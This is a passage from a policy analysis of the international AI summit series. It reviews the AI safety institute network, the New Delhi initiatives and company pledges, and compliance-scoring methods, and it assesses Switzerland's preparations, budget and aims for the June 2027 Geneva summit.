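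Their refusal could not block or weaken the report, because the writers decide what goes in and the countries' representatives only advise them. This is a considerable advantage over a declaration. The refusal still matters because shared evidence can change what governments want only if they trust it, and most frontier developers are American. The UN's Scientific Panel, which also has Bengio as a co-chair, now covers much of the same ground, so a future host may have to explain why governments need both.

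### The safety institutes changed their name and purpose

The network of AI safety institutes, which leaders supported in Seoul, began work in November 2024. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* lists its members two months later as Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU's AI Office. This list differs a little from the list of those that endorsed the Seoul Declaration. Germany and Italy had endorsed it but were not in the network, while Kenya was a member but had not endorsed it.

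In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. By then Britain and the United States had both removed "safety" from their institutes' names. Singh and colleagues write that the early institutes concentrated on managing risks and coordinating safety measurements across borders, and that bias was among their concerns. The institutes now seek voluntary commitments from companies, help set technical standards, and test models for national security dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

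The network's survival is fairly good evidence of agreement on conduct, because the American government kept its testers in the group while rejecting much of the language the summits had used to describe their work. How much the summits contributed is less clear. Singh and colleagues describe a "Bletchley effect", in which Britain, Singapore, the EU and the United States set up institutes. But Britain's institute grew out of a government task force on advanced models that had started months before the British summit. The American institute is stronger evidence of the effect, since the Biden administration announced it during the summit.

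China is not a member of the network, and Velasco and colleagues warned in 2025 that a summit series that relied heavily on it might discourage China from taking part. At a summer 2026 discussion that Tanner and colleagues describe, participants generally agreed that the world also needs independent evaluation beyond the government institutes.

### The New Delhi initiatives at the end of 2026

India's initiatives are less than a year old, so a lack of results does not yet prove that they have failed. The Global AI Impact Commons offers the most to inspect. It is a public collection of AI projects that have already helped farmers, patients, students or others. Each entry lists, in a standard format, the project's results and partners, and the money, skills and technology another country would need to copy it.

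One entry in the Commons describes Adalat AI, a system for courtrooms in India. Singh and colleagues say it needs modest resources and suits African countries that share India's common-law tradition, and that people there are now trying it. This is the kind of exchange India wanted, but the essay does not show that the African trials began because somebody read the entry. Carnegie India, which published the essay, also helped build the Commons.

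The future of the Commons depends on somebody checking new entries, correcting old ones and paying for both. Singh and colleagues warn that it will become unreliable without a permanent home and stable funding. They also suggest adding projects that failed or harmed users. A ministry deciding what to buy would probably learn more from these than from another successful project.

The public record for the Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI consists mainly of its text and a list of 25 endorsers, which is evidence of agreement on wording. A shared computing budget, or a data centre that opened its machines to researchers from poorer countries, would be evidence that the endorsers had acted on it. The Trusted AI Commons was still in development in February, so a library of tests used regularly in several countries would be progress.

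Another text from New Delhi, the Guiding Principles on Resilient, Innovative and Efficient AI, shows how little voluntary principles may affect policy at home. India supported the principles, which encourage systems that use less energy and water. Yet a developer can build a data centre in India without a full environmental impact assessment, and the government's efficiency guidelines for data centres are only advisory. Singh and colleagues cite estimates that the centres' water use may rise from about 150 billion litres in 2025 to 358 billion in 2030. India has not broken the principles and may yet act on them. When Singh and colleagues' essay appeared in April, the government had not published its draft of a new data centre policy.

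### What the companies promised in New Delhi

Thirteen developers, including Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and India's Sarvam AI, signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. They agreed to publish anonymous, combined data on how people use their systems, which would help governments study the effects on jobs and productivity. They also agreed to improve how they test their models in languages and cultures that developers have neglected.

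Both promises have the advantage of being easy to check, but some signatories were already doing what they promised. Anthropic began publishing an index of how people use Claude in February 2025, and OpenAI published a large study of ChatGPT use that September. OpenAI had also released a test of Indian languages and culture before the summit. Another report in the same series from either company would therefore be weak evidence that the New Delhi summit had influenced it, while a first report from a company that had never published one would be stronger evidence.

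In July, the participants that Tanner and colleagues describe still wanted more data on AI in real use, though they recognised obstacles to collecting it. A company's summary of its own records may help economists but leave out what a government most needs to know about harm.

Indian companies made the largest pledges of the week. Reliance Industries pledged $110 billion over seven years and Adani Enterprises $100 billion by 2035, mostly for data centres. Each pledge has a named company, an amount and a deadline, so it is easier to check than anything in the declaration. The summit may have affected the timing of the announcements more than the investment, since the Indian budget had just given cloud companies a long tax holiday.

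### How well governments keep other non-binding promises

Researchers have studied the promises of the G7 and G20 for much longer than those of AI summits. The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto picks about two dozen of the several hundred promises made at each summit. Its analysts, many of them students, score each member on each promise, giving +1 for full or nearly full compliance, 0 for partial compliance and −1 for none. They convert the average into a percentage, so that −1 becomes 0%, 0 becomes 50% and +1 becomes 100%. The long-run average is roughly 75% for the G7, and about 70% for the G20 in similar studies.

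A score of 75% could mean that governments kept three out of four promises, or that they kept half in full and the other half only partly.

An older study by the economists George von Furstenberg and Joseph Daniels gave a much lower average score, about a third, to the economic promises that the seven governments made at their summits from 1975 to 1989. The study looked at results such as growth and inflation, which governments control only in part, while the Toronto group mostly looks for action. This difference in method probably explains much of the gap between the two figures.

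In 1996 George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom raised a more basic objection to compliance scores. Governments may comply so often because they promise what they already intended to do. If eight of a declaration's ten promises describe existing policy, governments can keep those eight, ignore the two that require something new, and score 80% without having changed anything.

The New Delhi Declaration might score well by this method because governments can hardly fail to keep a promise to recognise the importance of something. The Seoul ministers would get the lowest mark because they set themselves a difficult task with a deadline. A host that cared about its score would therefore write easier promises. The fourth step of the procedure corrects for this by recording beside each mark whether the government had already adopted the policy before the summit.

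### Proposals for a more permanent structure

When the Seoul deadline for risk thresholds passed, no official was responsible for asking what had happened. A month earlier, in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, Velasco, Martinet and colleagues had proposed a small core team that would stay in place from one summit to the next, keep the records and support the host's staff. They preferred this to leaving everything to each host, or to an independent secretariat inside an international organisation, which would cost more and might make the series less flexible. The team could grow later if governments found it useful.

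They also wanted the previous, current and next hosts to work from a multi-year plan, though each host would keep the final say over its own summit's results. Between the annual summits, ministers and technical experts would meet to discuss new research and check progress on earlier promises. In a July 2026 update to *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, Velasco and others again argued for all of this and for separate tracks for frontier AI and wider subjects. The memo's many co-authors include Bengio, whose report depends on governments' continued interest.

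Some of this has happened without anyone adopting a rule. *Austragung eines KI-Gipfels in der Schweiz* (2026), by UVEK and EDA, the two Swiss ministries in charge of the Geneva summit, describes an informal "troika" of past, present and future hosts. Switzerland co-chaired a working group for the New Delhi summit, and the United Arab Emirates will co-chair the Geneva summit.

The same papers show the drawbacks of informality. No formal procedure existed for choosing the 2027 host, so India decided, and other countries also wanted the summit. Switzerland budgeted 130,000 Swiss francs (CHF) for its bid, which included an exhibition stand in New Delhi and an event at the World Economic Forum in Davos. In December 2025 its officials had "certain positive signals" from India but no official answer. They got one about 16 months before the Geneva summit, rather than the two years Velasco and colleagues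 had recommended.

There is a good case for leaving the summit series as it is, which the 2025 memo emphasizes. Leaders give time and prestige to a summit they can shape around their own interests. Formal rules might take that freedom away from hosts and deter governments that dislike binding themselves. The United States would probably object to even a small secretariat as another new institution. At the informal meeting in New Delhi, the United States and China supported the same text.

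The Toronto researchers do not need the G7's permission to grade its members on their promises, and a university could do the same for AI summits. It would not have access to confidential test results and could not make governments answer its letters. But before each summit it could publish a table showing who had promised what and whether they had acted on it, which might embarrass some governments into preparing an answer. Meetings of technical officials between summits are harder to replace, because these officials will share sensitive findings only with each other.

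### Switzerland's plans for June 2027

According to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications, the Geneva summit of 21 and 22 June 2027 has two priorities: using AI to bring prosperity to all, and making sure that people use it in a trustworthy, responsible and safe way. The Swiss Federal Council wants partnerships and joint approaches that last beyond the summit.

Consultations began early. GenAI Zürich and ICT4Peace's *Shaping Switzerland's AI Summit Strategy* (2026) collects ideas from the public and from an invitation-only round table in April, which two Swiss ambassadors helped moderate. A series of preparatory events called "Road to Geneva" followed. C4DT's *AI Sovereignty* (2026) describes one of them, a November conference on the dependence of middle powers on American and Chinese technology.

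Swiss officials have emphasised different aims to different audiences. In July the minister in charge, Albert Rösti, told the UN's Global Dialogue, on behalf of about 40 countries that support freedom online, that AI must be firmly rooted in human rights. He also said that Switzerland wanted the Geneva summit to address developing countries' participation and make governance work in practice, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). At a business forum in Bern in September, he said the main goal was to show that Switzerland is the best place to invest in AI, according to Netzwoche's *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel* (2026). France had similar hopes for the Paris summit.

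The Swiss government also wants to protect Geneva's role as a host of international organisations. In 2025, its communications and foreign affairs departments (UVEK and EDA) warned that UN headquarters was trying to move digital policy work to New York, that Gulf and European cities were courting international organisations, and that American policy was shrinking those that remained in Geneva. A successful summit would help the city regardless of its effect on AI.

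### What Switzerland can and cannot offer as host

In New Delhi, President Parmelin called Geneva "the epicentre of multilateralism", according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit*. The claim has some basis, since many governments already have diplomats in the city and the ITU planned to hold its own large AI conference there in the same week as the 2027 summit. Switzerland aims to be a fair mediator between the power blocs, according to SATW's *Genf als Bühne*, an interview with Ambassador Thomas Schneider.

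Switzerland has less money for its summit than earlier hosts had. Its latest estimate for the main event is about CHF 6 million, while UVEK and EDA put the British summit at about 43 million and the French one at about 11 million. They proposed a meeting of ministers partly because heads of state would add several million francs in security and other costs. Parmelin has since said that Geneva is ready to welcome leaders. Ministers attract less attention but may be better placed to agree on technical work, if their leaders have approved it.

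The draft budget of December 2025 set aside CHF 85,000 for the working groups that prepare the summit's substance and CHF 575,000 for publicity. These figures somewhat understate the spending on substance, because ministries pay their negotiators from other funds. Still, each of about five groups would have online sessions and only one meeting in person, which leaves little time to agree on how to test a frontier model.

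Companies, foundations and other partners pay part of the cost. Under the sponsorship terms in the same papers, a contribution of CHF 250,000 or more buys a place on a panel in the official programme. The Federal Council said in August that contributions will not influence the agenda or political outcomes. Even if contributions do not affect the text, sponsors could still get a better chance than campaigners to speak to ministers.

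Some Swiss politicians want more from the summit than their government does. Linda de Ventura, a Social Democrat, and 14 other members of parliament asked the government to use the Geneva summit to start work on a binding agreement on severe AI risks. The government opposes their motion, although it partly shares their concern, according to Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026). Members of all parliamentary groups have also demanded that the summit put global risks first, as Schurter reported in *Bundesrat Rösti will schwache KI-Regulierung* (2026).

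The Swiss government is more open to demands that stop short of a treaty. Andrey (2026), a Green member of parliament, says in *Der Genfer KI-Gipfel muss Resultate bringen* that the government now supports a cross-party motion for greater ambition and matching funds. He wants international rules for extreme risks and an independent Swiss laboratory whose tests of AI models other countries would trust. Singh and colleagues similarly suggest that Geneva discuss a CERN-like institution to audit models, since few developing countries can afford to audit them alone. They think the leading AI countries have little appetite for a global watchdog with powers like those of the nuclear inspectors. A testing centre that governments could use voluntarily has a better chance, and Fabiola Gianotti, who ran CERN for ten years, is unusually well qualified to propose one.

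### Signs that Geneva has gone beyond wording

The number of endorsers will be the first figure in the news, and it will not be much help. These would be better signs:

- Governments make at least one promise that gives a named ministry or agency a task and a date before the 2028 summit.
- The hosts publish an account of earlier promises, including the abandoned Seoul thresholds and the state of the New Delhi initiatives.
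- The United States and China both join a specific technical project, such as common terms for reporting AI accidents or an exchange of testing methods.
- Somebody provides staff or money for work after June 2027.
- The Emirates agree to put unfinished work on their own agenda.

The American and Chinese project would be the most important of these, but it is the least likely. It would also need the fourth step of the procedure, because the two governments have been discussing an exchange of testing methods on their own. If they announced in Geneva what their officials had already agreed elsewhere, Switzerland would have contributed only a venue.

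The Council of the European Union circulated drafts of the Paris and New Delhi texts in the days before those summits, and it may do so again in June 2027. A reader could then compare the draft with the final version to see whether a date or the name of an agency that had to act was removed.
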